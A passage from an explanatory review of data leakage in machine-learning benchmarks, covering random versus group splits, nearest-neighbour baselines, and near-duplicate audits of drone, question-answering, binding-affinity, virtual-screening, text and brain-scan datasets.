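Records from the same source usually leak almost completely. If a researcher cuts each recording into 50 segments and splits the segments at random, the formula with m = 50 gives a probability of almost 1 that a test segment has a companion in training. The test set then has no clean records to compare with the leaked ones, and S equals a_leaked. If every segment of a recording has the same label, a model can learn to recognise the recording by its background noise and look up the label, even when the segments are not near-duplicates.

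Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, works out when this is possible for models that identify drones from their radio signals. In the theoretical model there are two drone types, R recordings of each, and d features per segment. A segment x from recording r of drone type y is

x = m_y + ν_r + ε.

- m_y is the signal of the drone type. It affects only one feature, where the two types have means Δ apart.
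- ν_r is the signature of the recording, such as interference from nearby Wi-Fi. It affects the other d − 1 features, is the same for all segments of the recording, and has standard deviation λ across recordings.
- ε is noise that differs from segment to segment, with standard deviation σ in every feature.

Shulman's first proposition is that no classifier can exceed an accuracy of ACC* = Φ(Δ/2σ) on a segment from a new recording, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best rule puts a threshold halfway between the two means. The other features cannot help, because the signature of a new recording is unrelated to its drone type.

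Under a random split, however, a classifier can use the signatures. A linear classifier needs a flat boundary that puts all recordings of one type on one side and all those of the other type on the other. A lemma by Thomas Cover gives the probability that such a boundary, passing through the origin, exists for N points in n dimensions:

C(N, n) = 2^(1−N) × Σ binom(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to n − 1.

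The probability of separation is 1 when N is at most n, and falls to one half at N = 2n. Here N = 2R, where R is the number of recordings per type, and n = d − 1, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, separation is certain for up to nine recordings per type and has a probability of one half at 19.

Shulman's second proposition combines these results. When signatures are much stronger than noise, a linear classifier can reach nearly 100% accuracy under a random split with probability C(2R, d − 1). The inflation is then about 1 − ACC*. Accuracy under a random split should fall as R grows and separation becomes unlikely. Under a group split by recording, accuracy is at most ACC* on average and can drop to chance if strong signatures hide the one useful feature.

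To test this, Shulman simulated data with 20 features, eight recordings per type, 50 segments per recording and an ACC* of about 0.65. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Accuracies are averages over ten simulated datasets:

| Strength of signatures (λ, with σ = 1) | Random split | Group split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.600 |
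| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.497 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

The gap reaches 0.5, more than the predicted 1 − ACC* of 0.35, because the forest learned the signatures instead of the drone signal. Its accuracy on new recordings fell to chance, while the prediction assumes that it would reach ACC*.

The number of recordings mattered less than the lemma might suggest. At λ = 2, raising R from 2 to 32 lowered the random-split accuracy only from 0.999 to 0.972, although the probability of a linear separation at R = 32 is below 0.1%. As Shulman notes, a random forest doesn't need a linear boundary. Neither does 1-NN, which Shulman did not test. At λ = 2, the expected squared distance between two segments is 40 if they share a recording and 192 if they don't, so the nearest neighbour would almost always come from the same recording.

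For real data, Shulman used DroneRF, a public set of radio recordings, but could compare only two drone models, the AR and the Bebop, with four recordings each. The macro-F1 score (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) was 0.74 when segments were split at random and 0.46, about chance, when whole recordings were held out. A separate comparison that also held out whole recordings gave 0.52. With eight recordings, neither figure is precise, and Shulman's error bars are narrow because they come from resampling individual predictions, not recordings. The theory predicts a random-split score near 1 for so few recordings, so the observed 0.74 suggests that the signatures in the real recordings were only partly recognisable.

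Inflation should be smaller when the task is easy, since a model that is nearly always right can improve little by recognising recordings. The drone-sound results in *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) fit this. The dataset's 1,332 drone files came from only 257 recording sessions, and grouping files by recording in the split lowered the share of drones detected, at a 5% false-alarm rate, from 0.937 to 0.875.

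In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) proposed a test for whether a classifier trained on medical data recognises patients instead of disease. They shuffle the diagnoses among patients, giving all of a patient's records the same new label, and retrain the classifier. The shuffled labels carry no medical information, so a score above chance must come mainly from recognising patients.

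In one simulation, 20 patients had 10 to 20 records each, and the disease had no effect on the data. A random split of the records still gave an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. With shuffled diagnoses the median AUC was still 0.77, so nearly all of the classifier's advantage over chance came from recognising patients. Splitting by patient gave an AUC of 0.57 with the original diagnoses and about 0.5 with shuffled ones.

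Chaibub Neto and colleagues report an objection by Little and colleagues that a low score under a group split may reflect underfitting. If patients differ greatly, holding some out entirely can leave the model with too little variety to learn the disease. The test addresses part of this objection, because underfitting cannot explain a high AUC on shuffled diagnoses. Underfitting could still explain part of the gap between the two splits when the diagnoses are real. A small excess over 0.5 is also weak evidence, because shuffled diagnoses gave a median AUC of 0.55 in a simulation where patients differed only by disease.

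Han and Zhou separated the effect of a shared source from that of duplicates. They removed all duplicates of the test cells and kept the test set and the size of the training set fixed. Including other cells from the same publications in the training data still lowered the average error by 0.22 percentage points of efficiency, and including cells from the same institutions but different publications lowered it by 0.11. The models never received the name of the publication or institution, so the recipes must have contained some information about the source.

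## What a high nearest-neighbour score shows

When 1-NN scores about as well as trained models, researchers often conclude that the benchmark tests little more than recall. The argument runs as follows:

1. 1-NN can only copy the label of a training record.
2. On this benchmark, 1-NN scores nearly as high as the trained models.
3. So the benchmark score does not show that the trained models do more than copy.

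A high 1-NN score does not establish that the trained models copy. Nor does it establish that the dataset contains duplicates, because the closest training record may be a near-duplicate or just another member of the same class. How much the score proves therefore depends on which test records it comes from.

### Repeated questions

Lewis and colleagues made this argument about open-domain question answering, in which a model gets a factual question without a passage that contains the answer. They had three experts look for repeated questions because they didn't trust rules or paraphrase classifiers to find them. For each sampled test question, the experts saw up to 50 training questions with a similar answer and marked any that asked the same thing. A test question counted as new if no training question had a similar answer. On 100 questions that two people annotated, they agreed 93% of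 the time.

In Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, each repeated test question had 2.8 counterparts in the training set on average.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions. FiD, RAG and DPR look up passages in Wikipedia, while T5-11B and BART are language models that answer without looking anything up. Both 1-NN models find the closest training question. The TF-IDF model compares questions by their words, giving rare words more weight, and the "dense" model compares vectors from DPR's trained retriever.

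| Model | All questions | Repeated question (32.5%) | New question, known answer (31.1%) | Answer not in training (36.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| 1-NN, dense | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| 1-NN, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

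The dense 1-NN model scored 26.7 and BART 26.5, a difference that chance could easily explain with 3,610 test questions. 1-NN also led on TriviaQA (28.9 to 26.7), while BART led on WebQuestions (27.4 to 26.4). The second premise therefore holds for BART.

Repeated questions supply 0.325 × 69.4, or about 22.6, of the 26.7 points that 1-NN scored. New questions whose answers appear in the training set add 2.2 points, and the rest add nothing. The parts fall two points short of the total, presumably because the breakdown relies on a sample of 1,000 questions. The zero in the last column is guaranteed, since 1-NN can only return answers from the training set. BART's 0.8 is more informative because BART could in principle produce any answer, but it almost never got one right that it hadn't seen in training.

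By the same calculation, FiD scores 23.2 points on repeated questions, about as many as 1-NN, and another 27.6 points on the other two groups. The 1-NN score shows that a model can score about 22 points on this benchmark through recall. It doesn't show that FiD's other points came from recall, and the breakdown suggests that most did not.

The columns still don't measure memorization alone. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are more likely to appear in the training set. The questions in the last column therefore have rarer answers and may be harder for any model.

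### Look-alike molecules in PDBbind

Drug designers want to predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. Researchers train many models for this task on PDBbind, a database of about 19,400 protein–ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, and test them on CASF-2016, a set of 285 complexes. Binding strength is given in pK, a logarithmic scale where one unit is a factor of ten.

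Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, looked for near-duplicates between the two sets. They compared complexes on four measures:

- the TM score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two protein structures are;
- the Tanimoto score T, which also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two ligands are;
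- the r.m.s.d., which measures how far apart the ligands lie once the proteins have been aligned;
- the difference in pK.

*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* removed a training complex if it and some test complex had a TM score above 0.8, a T + (1 − r.m.s.d.) above 0.8, and pK values within one unit of each other, where T is the Tanimoto similarity of the ligands. It also removed a training complex if the ligands were nearly identical (T above 0.9) and the pK values were within one unit, however different the proteins were. This removed 711 of 18,623 training complexes. Before the filtering, 49% of the test complexes had a close match in the training set. In one example from the paper's supplement, the ligands are identical, the TM score is 0.99, the ligand r.m.s.d. is 0.33 ångströms, and the pK values differ by 0.27.

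A second pass removed near-duplicates within the training set. It used stricter thresholds (1.3 for the combined ligand score and 0.5 for pK) and repeatedly deleted the complex with the most near-duplicates until no near-duplicates were left. This removed another 1,451 complexes. Graber and colleagues call the resulting dataset PDBbind CleanSplit.

Their copying baseline finds the five training complexes most similar to a test complex and averages their pK values, so it is a form of 5-NN. A second version looks only at the ligands. They also retrained Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018, and built a network of their own called GEMS. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square error, in pK units) on CASF-2016 after training on each dataset:

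| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of five most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without protein data | 1.424 | 1.572 |

GenScore, the only other published model successfully retrained, lost much less performance than Pafnucy and had an error of 1.362 on CleanSplit. That error is slightly understated because the scoring script first fits GenScore's outputs to the test set's measured values.

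On the original data, the copying baseline did about as well as some published networks but much worse than Pafnucy. The second premise therefore fails for Pafnucy, and the 1-NN argument would have given no reason to suspect it. Yet Pafnucy's error rose by 0.44 on CleanSplit, more than three times as much as the baseline's. A mediocre nearest-neighbour score therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is free of leakage. Averaging five neighbours dilutes a single close match, and a neural network may also find a better measure of similarity than the one a researcher chose.

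The filter probably exaggerates these losses somewhat. It deletes a look-alike only if its pK is close to that of the test complex, and keeps those with a different pK because a model can learn from them which small changes matter. A method that copies labels from the remaining look-alikes would therefore make inaccurate predictions. Removing all look-alikes would give a fairer estimate of the inflation.

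On the 144 test complexes that never had a look-alike, GEMS's error fell from 1.483 when trained on PDBbind to 1.367 when trained on the filtered CleanSplit. The overall errors imply that its error on the other 141 complexes rose from about 0.88 to about 1.24. The test complexes are the same in both cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain the rise. The misleading look-alikes may explain part of it.

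Two other results suggest that models trained on PDBbind relied on memorization. GEMS had an error of 1.424 without any information about the protein, lower than that of several published models that received it. Using more dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorization, improved the cross-validation scores of GEMS but worsened its test scores. When GEMS was trained on CleanSplit instead, the two scores rose together.

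The final ranking is less certain. GEMS also did much worse on CleanSplit at first and recovered only after Graber and colleagues redesigned it, but they did not redesign Pafnucy or GenScore. A preliminary version of GEMS had an error equivalent to about 1.5 pK units on 295 complexes chosen to be unlike the training data. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) therefore starts with CleanSplit and adds tests on unseen proteins. According to *HonestAffinity* (2026), a separate reorganization, Leak Proof PDBBind, lowered the correlation between predicted and measured binding by 0.10 to 0.20 for several models.

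### A tie on LIT-PCBA

LIT-PCBA is a benchmark for virtual screening, in which a model ranks a large collection of molecules so that chemists can test the most promising ones. For each of 15 protein targets, it provides training and test molecules labelled active or inactive, and a few "query" ligands known to bind the protein. A common score is the 1% enrichment factor, the number of actives in the top 1% of the ranking divided by the number expected from a random ranking.

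In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) ranked each test molecule by its similarity to the closest active molecule in the training set. This baseline, which involves no learning, had a median enrichment factor of 4.15 over the 15 targets, the same as EspSim and ShapeSim, two neural networks from the CHEESE system that compare molecules in three dimensions. Huang and colleagues call this match the central finding of their audit and conclude that the benchmark is "fundamentally compromised".

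The tie in the medians is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on one active per method. For all three methods, the median target is the protein MTORC1, which has 24 actives in the test set, and an enrichment factor of 4.15 means that exactly one of them reached the top 1%. Five of the 15 targets have fewer than ten test actives, so one molecule can change a result substantially. The baseline's mean enrichment factor is 4.35, lower than EspSim's 4.66 and ShapeSim's 5.21. A variant that also uses similarity to the query ligands has a mean of 5.83, but it only equals ShapeSim, rather than beating it, when each score is divided by the highest possible score for its target.

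All the scores are also low, with the baseline's median at about 4% of the highest possible enrichment. A copying method can match trained models either because the benchmark is easy to solve by copying or because none of the methods solve it. The second explanation seems more likely here.

Huang and colleagues found 2,491 inactive molecules that appear in both the training and test sets, ignoring differences in three-dimensional arrangement. These can't have helped the baseline, which doesn't use training inactives, though they could help a model that trains on both classes. The baseline could benefit from the more than 350 pairs of similar actives with one molecule in each set, but 323 of those pairs belong to one target, ALDH1. Huang and colleagues list no such pairs for the target VDR, where the baseline had an enrichment factor of 7.27 and beat both networks, so its success there probably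 came from ordinary chemical similarity.

Even a single copy can raise the score a lot in this kind of test. For the target PKM2, one query ligand is also in the test set, so any method that compares molecules with the queries will rank it first. The test set has 136 actives among 61,143 molecules, so a random ranking would put an average of 0.136 actives in the top 61 (the top 0.1%). If the copy is ranked first and the other molecules are ranked at random, the average rises to 1.13, which is an enrichment factor of 8.3.

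### AVE bias

The idea of judging drug-discovery benchmarks by how well 1-NN does on them is older. Wallach and Heifets (2017), in *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization*, proposed a measure called asymmetric validation embedding (AVE) bias. Let V be a set of test molecules, T a set of training molecules, and d a distance between 0 and 1. Then:

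- S(V, T, d) is the share of molecules in V whose closest molecule in T is nearer than d;
- H(V, T) is the average of S(V, T, d) over d = 0, 0.01, 0.02, up to 1.

With subscripts a for actives and i for inactives, the bias B is the sum of two gaps:

- for test actives, the gap is H(V_a, T_a) − H(V_a, T_i);
- for test inactives, the gap is H(V_i, T_i) − H(V_i, T_a).

If the closest molecule in T is at distance δ, about a fraction 1 − δ of the thresholds lie above δ, so H is roughly the average similarity between a test molecule and its closest training molecule. The gap for actives measures how much closer test actives are to training actives than to training inactives, and the gap for inactives measures how much closer test inactives are to training inactives than to training actives. 1-NN classifies a molecule correctly when its closest neighbour of the same class is nearer than its closest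 neighbour of the other class, so B is the sum, over the two classes, of the average margin by which 1-NN is right.

A high AVE bias is not evidence of near-duplicates, because the score depends on differences between similarities. If a test active has a similarity of 0.9 to the closest training active and 0.5 to the closest training inactive, and a test inactive has similarities of 0.8 to the closest training inactive and 0.4 to the closest training active, the AVE bias is (0.9 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8. If all four similarities drop by 0.3, the bias is still 0.8. Wallach and Heifets use this example to argue that deleting close pairs isn't enough, since a model can still copy the label of a distant neighbour.

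They computed the bias for seven benchmarks and compared it with model performance. On the largest, with 560 protein targets, random forests had an average AUC of 0.85 and 1-NN had 0.76. Differences in bias between targets accounted for 71% of the variance in the random forests' AUC. Across all seven benchmarks and three kinds of trained model, this share ranged from 29% to 88%, including on benchmarks whose makers had already tried to reduce redundancy.

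In another experiment, they trained models for one protein with the actives of a different protein, excluding any that resembled the first protein's actives, so the models should have done no better than chance. On average they did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.52 for 1-NN and 0.56 to 0.60 for the others, but all except 1-NN exceeded 0.9 in the cases with the highest bias. The models had learned to recognise the inactives, which is good evidence that some of these tests can be solved without any information about what binds to the protein.

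The correlations are weaker evidence. If the molecules that bind to a protein really do share a structure, actives will cluster together, the bias will be high, and a model that has learned the structure will do well. Wallach and Heifets also treat any gap between training and test scores as overfitting by definition. Since 1-NN scores 100% on its training data, it overfits by that definition on every benchmark where it makes a test error. They acknowledge that the measure depends on how molecules are represented. If the label were a feature, the bias would be at its highest, but there would be no reason to remove it.

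### High scores without duplicates

The main objection to the 1-NN argument is that nearest-neighbour classification is a legitimate way to learn. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as a training set of independent records grows without limit, the error rate R of 1-NN satisfies

R* ≤ R ≤ R* × (2 − M × R* / (M − 1)),

where M is the number of classes and R* is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. For two classes, the upper limit is 2R*(1 − R*).

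In the two-class case, let η be the probability that a record at point x belongs to the first class. As the training set grows, the nearest neighbour gets so close to x that its label also has probability η of being the first class. 1-NN makes a mistake if the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). The best classifier always picks the more likely class, so its error probability r is the smaller of η and 1 − η. The error probability of 1-NN at x is therefore 2r(1 − r), and averaging over all points gives the bound. As the training set grows, the error rate of 1-NN would approach at most 9.5% if the Bayes error were 5%, and zero if the Bayes error were zero.

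This doesn't require duplicates, only a training set dense enough that every test record has a close neighbour. The theorem doesn't give the required size, which for data with many features can be far larger than any real dataset. But it does show that copying labels can be nearly as good as any method, so the first premise is less damaging than it sounds.

The derivation treats the neighbour's label as an independent draw, but a duplicate usually has the same label as the original, even when that label is wrong. Suppose that a random 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong and that the classes are otherwise easy to tell apart. No classifier can be expected to score above 90% on new records, and 1-NN would approach 82%. On exact copies with copied labels, 1-NN would score 100%. A 1-NN score above the ceiling set by random labelling errors is therefore strong evidence of duplicates,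 provided that someone has measured those errors independently.

A good representation can also make 1-NN strong. In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) ran 1-NN on eight language classification tasks with different embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for two embeddings. The general one comes from SimCSE, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The other comes from RoBERTa, a language model, after training on the task's labels.

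| Task | Random guessing | 1-NN, general embedding | 1-NN, task-trained embedding | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic of a news article) | 25.7 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film review) | 48.9 | 78.9 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33.2 | 45.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| WinoGrande (which of two words fills a gap) | 49.6 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 78.4 |

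On MNLI, switching from a general embedding to a trained one raised the 1-NN score from 45.9% to 89.1% on the same data and split. Yet the neighbours found with the trained embedding shared only 12% of their words with the test record on average, compared with 34% for the general embedding. Training had moved records with the same label close together, so copying the neighbour's label worked despite the low word overlap. A high 1-NN score in a model's own trained embedding is therefore almost no evidence of duplicates. This matters less for Lewis and colleagues, whose dense model also uses a trained embedding, because their TF-IDF version scored 22.2 without any training.

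Kambhatla and colleagues interpret high scores as a sign of overlap between training and test data, using "overlap" to mean similar content rather than copies. Even with the general embedding, a score of 89.8% on AG News may only show that articles on the same topic resemble each other.

### Telling the two apart

Several checks can help to decide whether a 1-NN score comes from near-duplicates or ordinary similarity.

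Measuring accuracy at different distances from the nearest training record can help show what drives the score. If near-duplicates drive it, accuracy should be very high for test records nearly identical to a training record and drop sharply beyond that, rather than decline gradually as it should if ordinary similarity is responsible. *Refnd* (2026) evaluates two models that predict how well peptides kill microbes. Under a random split, their predictions had average correlations of 0.60 and 0.66 with the measured values, and the models did much better on peptides with highly similar neighbours in the training set.

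Test records close to the training set may also be easier, so comparing accuracy on close and distant records can, on its own, overstate the effect of leakage. In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) studied models that identify molecules from their mass spectra. Accuracy was substantially higher for test molecules with a close relative in the training set. But when they retrained one component without those relatives (Tanimoto similarity of 0.7 or more), accuracy fell only from 7.95% to 6.41% with 2.5 million training molecules, and from 9.50% to 8.99% with 50 million. They did not retrain another component, which may have been trained on similar molecules, so these drops could understate the effect.

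Kambhatla and colleagues summarize distance with a score called InsSim, the average similarity between a test record and its k closest training records:

InsSim(x) = (1/k) × Σ sim(x, xᵢ), with k = 5.

InsSim uses cosine similarity, as with CLIP. With the general embedding and the full training sets, dataset averages ranged from 0.52 for a set of yes/no common-sense questions to 0.75 for AG News. But InsSim is poor at detecting single copies, because it averages over several neighbours. A test record with one exact copy and four neighbours at a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.6, the same as a record with five neighbours at 0.6. The similarity to the closest record would be more useful for finding leaks.

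If a test record has one copy in training, 1-NN predicts from that copy alone, while 5-NN gives it one vote out of five. In the mushroom example, entering every mushroom twice raised the leave-one-out score of 1-NN from 60% to 100%, but 3-NN scores only 60% on the doubled table. Its three votes come from the held-out mushroom's copy and both copies of the nearest other mushroom, so it predicts the other mushroom's label. With two classes and every record entered exactly twice, 3-NN gives the same answers as 1-NN on the original table, apart from ties in distance.

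Without many duplicates, more neighbours usually help, because a vote or average smooths out noise. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) reports correlations between predicted and measured properties for three sets of molecules, each with 1,000 training records:

| Dataset | 1 neighbour | 5 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
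| QM7 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

If 1-NN clearly beats 5-NN, a likely reason is that some test samples have a single copy in the training set. Small classes could also cause this, since the right class may have too few members to win a vote among five neighbours. Comparing the two scores also misses larger groups of duplicates, because they can raise the 5-NN score too. In Natural Questions, a repeated test question has 2.8 counterparts in training on average, often enough to win the 5-NN vote.

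**1-NN before and after deduplication.** Removing near-duplicates should lower the 1-NN score a lot if the score depended on them, as it did on the malware images, and hardly at all if it came from ordinary similarity. The similarity threshold for removal has to be strict, because a loose one also removes ordinary neighbours, which lowers the score on almost any dataset. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds on a fixed test set helps tell the two cases apart. A large drop at the strictest threshold points to near-duplicates, while a slow decline as the threshold loosens points to ordinary similarity.

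**Records where copying fails.** The previous checks are about the dataset. To find out whether a trained model does more than copy, researchers can score it on the test records that 1-NN gets wrong. Kambhatla and colleagues did this for RoBERTa, using the general embedding to find neighbours:

| Task | Share of records where copying fails | RoBERTa where copying works | RoBERTa where copying fails |
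|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 10.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| SST-2 | 21.1% | 98.7% | 88.6% |
| MNLI | 54.1% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| WinoGrande | 48.2% | 78.2% | 78.6% |

RoBERTa does more than copy its nearest neighbour, since it is right on most records where copying gives the wrong answer. Its lower score on AG News is hard to interpret, because when Kambhatla and colleagues inspected 100 copying failures from five tasks, most involved an ambiguous or incorrect label on one of the two records.

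Neighbours still seem to influence the model, since a close neighbour with the wrong label appears to lower its accuracy. Among MNLI records where copying fails, RoBERTa scored 89.4% on the 30% with the lowest InsSim and 86.4% on the 30% with the highest. On ANLI, a harder task of the same kind, the corresponding scores were 60.3% and 49.2%.

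## Why the leak is hard to notice

The checks above help only researchers who already suspect a leak, and a leaky benchmark gives them little reason to suspect one. The usual signs of memorization are missing, and the information that would identify related records is often lost before the dataset is released.

### Missing warning signs

Researchers normally look for memorization by comparing a model's training and validation results. If the training results keep improving while the validation results stall, the model is memorizing. This works only if the validation records are new to the model. A random split gives validation and test records the same chance of having a near-duplicate in training, which is why the two leak rates in RVL-CDIP were almost equal.

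DermaMNIST, a benchmark of skin-lesion images, also has leakage in both its validation and test sets. Its training set shares 332 lesions with the validation set and 641 with the test set, which is about twice as large, according to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024). Memorization therefore raises accuracy on both sets, so researchers who choose a model by its validation accuracy may choose the one that memorizes most.

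*BrainFusionNet* describes a network that sorts brain scans into three tumour types and "no tumour". The network made only three errors on the 1,600 test images of a popular Kaggle dataset. According to the paper, the similar final training and validation losses indicate that the network did not memorize its training data. But *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of the test images in this dataset had a copy in the training set, counting mirrored and rotated copies. The network may still have learned something general, but its loss curves can't show whether it did.

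A separate test on 800 slices from another collection is better evidence. The network scored 98.25% there, but the task was only to detect one type of tumour, so the result doesn't confirm its accuracy on all four classes.

Cross-validation can hide the leak even though it tests the model on every record. Every fold leaks at about the same rate, so the scores agree with one another, and the small spread looks like reliability. *BrainFusionNet* reports 98.92% ± 0.17 over five folds and treats this as evidence of stable performance. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* gives a similar example with a single split. When segments of one person's brain-wave recording could fall on both sides of the split, a network appeared to diagnose Alzheimer's disease with 99.8% accuracy and an interval of only 99.1% to 100.0%.

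Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, compared how much scores varied under two kinds of split. They classified encrypted network traffic by the type of app that produced it, using 164,348 stretches of traffic cut from 75 recordings, each of a single app. The macro-F1 score was 0.992 ± 0.001 over eight random splits, but 0.567 ± 0.038 when they kept each recording entirely in the training set or the test set (a group split). The inflated score had a much smaller error bar. That error bar shows how much the score would change with another random split, not how well the classifier would do on new recordings. Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because some apps have only one or two recordings, and a group split can remove such an app from the training set entirely.

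*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, calls random splits and ordinary cross-validation a recurring weakness, because neighbouring sensor readings in these data are strongly correlated.

Where leaky splits are common, very high scores also look normal. *More slices, less truth* reports that medical imaging studies usually report over 95% accuracy when they choose test images at random, but only 60% to 90% when they test on patients who are not in the training set. A researcher who splits the data correctly may therefore seem to have built a worse model.

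Sometimes the problem is noticed only when others try to repeat the work. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a failed attempt to reproduce accuracies of up to 99.99% on brain scans. The results came much closer to the published ones when slices from one person could appear in both the training and test sets, but the median accuracy was still only 84%. A leak in the original study is therefore plausible but not proven.

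### Inherited splits, lost identifiers and merged datasets

Many benchmarks come with an official split. Using it makes results comparable, but any leak in it affects everyone's results. The creators' assurances may also be wrong. The curator of the Kaggle brain-scan dataset states that version 2, released in February 2026, has no duplicates and no overlap between training and test images. Duong and colleagues found copies of 79% of the test images in that version. They also reviewed seven recent studies that used partly quantum networks to classify brain scans. None reported a search for duplicates, and only one split the data by patient.

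Identifiers often disappear when someone republishes data. Most of the tumour images in the Kaggle dataset come from a collection on the data-sharing site figshare, which gives a patient number for every slice, but the Kaggle version omits these numbers. *BrainFusionNet* mentions the lack of patient identifiers and uses ordinary cross-validation as an additional check. This cannot solve the problem, because slices from one patient can still fall into different folds.

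Merging datasets creates further overlaps. COVIDx, a set of chest X-rays, combines several collections that share some of their sources. Its creators removed images with the same source address, but *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) points out two remaining records that describe a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C in nearly the same words.

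Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, looked for such overlaps in 564,885 three-dimensional medical images from 1,034 public datasets. They treated the 782 datasets from one repository as a single dataset, which left 253, and found overlaps for 136 of them. At least one duplicate existed for 64,888 images, or 11%. The true number is probably higher, because when they inspected 4,000 pairs of similar images that their automatic search had not flagged, 974 were duplicates, many of them different versions of the same scan.

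Some overlaps pass through several datasets. The liver scans in the LiTS dataset also appear in a larger collection, AbdomenCT-1K, which is itself part of the still larger CADS. A researcher who trains a model on CADS and tests it on LiTS may therefore be testing it on its own training images, and couldn't tell this from the datasets' names. Two datasets can also overlap because both took images from a third. This is a serious problem because researchers normally test on an external dataset to find out whether a model has only learned the peculiarities of its own benchmark.

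### Three brain-tumour datasets

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found several of these problems together in three public datasets of brain scans:

- Nickparvar, the Kaggle dataset used for *BrainFusionNet*;
- SARTAJ, which has 3,264 images in the same four classes;
- Navoneel, which has 253 images labelled only "tumour" or "no tumour".

They reduced each image to 64 × 64 pixels and counted two images as near-duplicates if their pixel values had a correlation of at least 0.98. As a control, they ran the same search on a set of chest X-rays. Navoneel has no official split, so it is not in the table.

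| Dataset | Test images | Near-duplicate in training | Identical file in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickparvar | 1,600 | 460 (28.8%) | 0 |
| SARTAJ | 394 | 259 (65.7%) | 88 (22.3%) |
| Chest X-rays (control) | 624 | 0 | 0 |

The result for Nickparvar hardly depends on the threshold, since 432 test images still had a near-duplicate at a correlation of 0.995.

Nickparvar also contains 82.9% of SARTAJ and 48.6% of Navoneel. Nickparvar's description names SARTAJ as a source, but Vangala and colleagues say that studies using both datasets don't appear to account for the overlap. If a researcher trained a model on all of Nickparvar and used SARTAJ as an external test set, about four in five test images would already be in the training set. Removing the overlap leaves only 559 SARTAJ images and 130 Navoneel images.

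Vangala and colleagues matched the images to the figshare collection to find out which patients they came from. The collection has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 per patient, so a random split puts nearly every patient in both the training and test sets. Vangala's team could trace 201 of Nickparvar's test images, a small part of the test set, and 192 of these (95.5%) shared a patient with the training set. Duong and colleagues, who also looked for mirrored and rotated images, traced 917 test images, and all but two shared a patient with the training set.

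The datasets also have a flaw unrelated to copies. In Nickparvar, the images without tumours come from a different source than most of the images with tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of 0.959. ResNet-50 scored 0.967 on the same task, and the best network scored 0.989.

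The networks receive only resized pixels, not file properties, so this doesn't prove that they identify the source. But differences in framing or brightness could reveal it. Duong and colleagues found some support for this when they covered the tumours with uniform grey. One classifier's accuracy on the tumour images fell only from 85.6% to 83.0%, and it labelled just 0.5% of them "no tumour". The grey patch still showed the tumour's location and size, which may have helped the classifier classify the tumour type, but its choice between tumour and no tumour can't have depended much on what the tumour looked like.

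Cross-validation can mislead. On the chest X-rays, a classifier based on file properties scored 0.992 in cross-validation within the training set, but 0.496, or chance, on the official test set.

### The score that did not fall

Vangala and colleagues trained nine networks on Nickparvar, three times each. They tested them on all 1,600 test images and again on the 1,140 left after removing the 460 near-duplicates. Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 0.009 after the removal. The best network scored 0.950 on both test sets, while the weakest rose from 0.589 to 0.622.

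They offer three possible explanations:

1. The leaked images may be no easier than the others, and perhaps harder, since the weakest networks did better without them.
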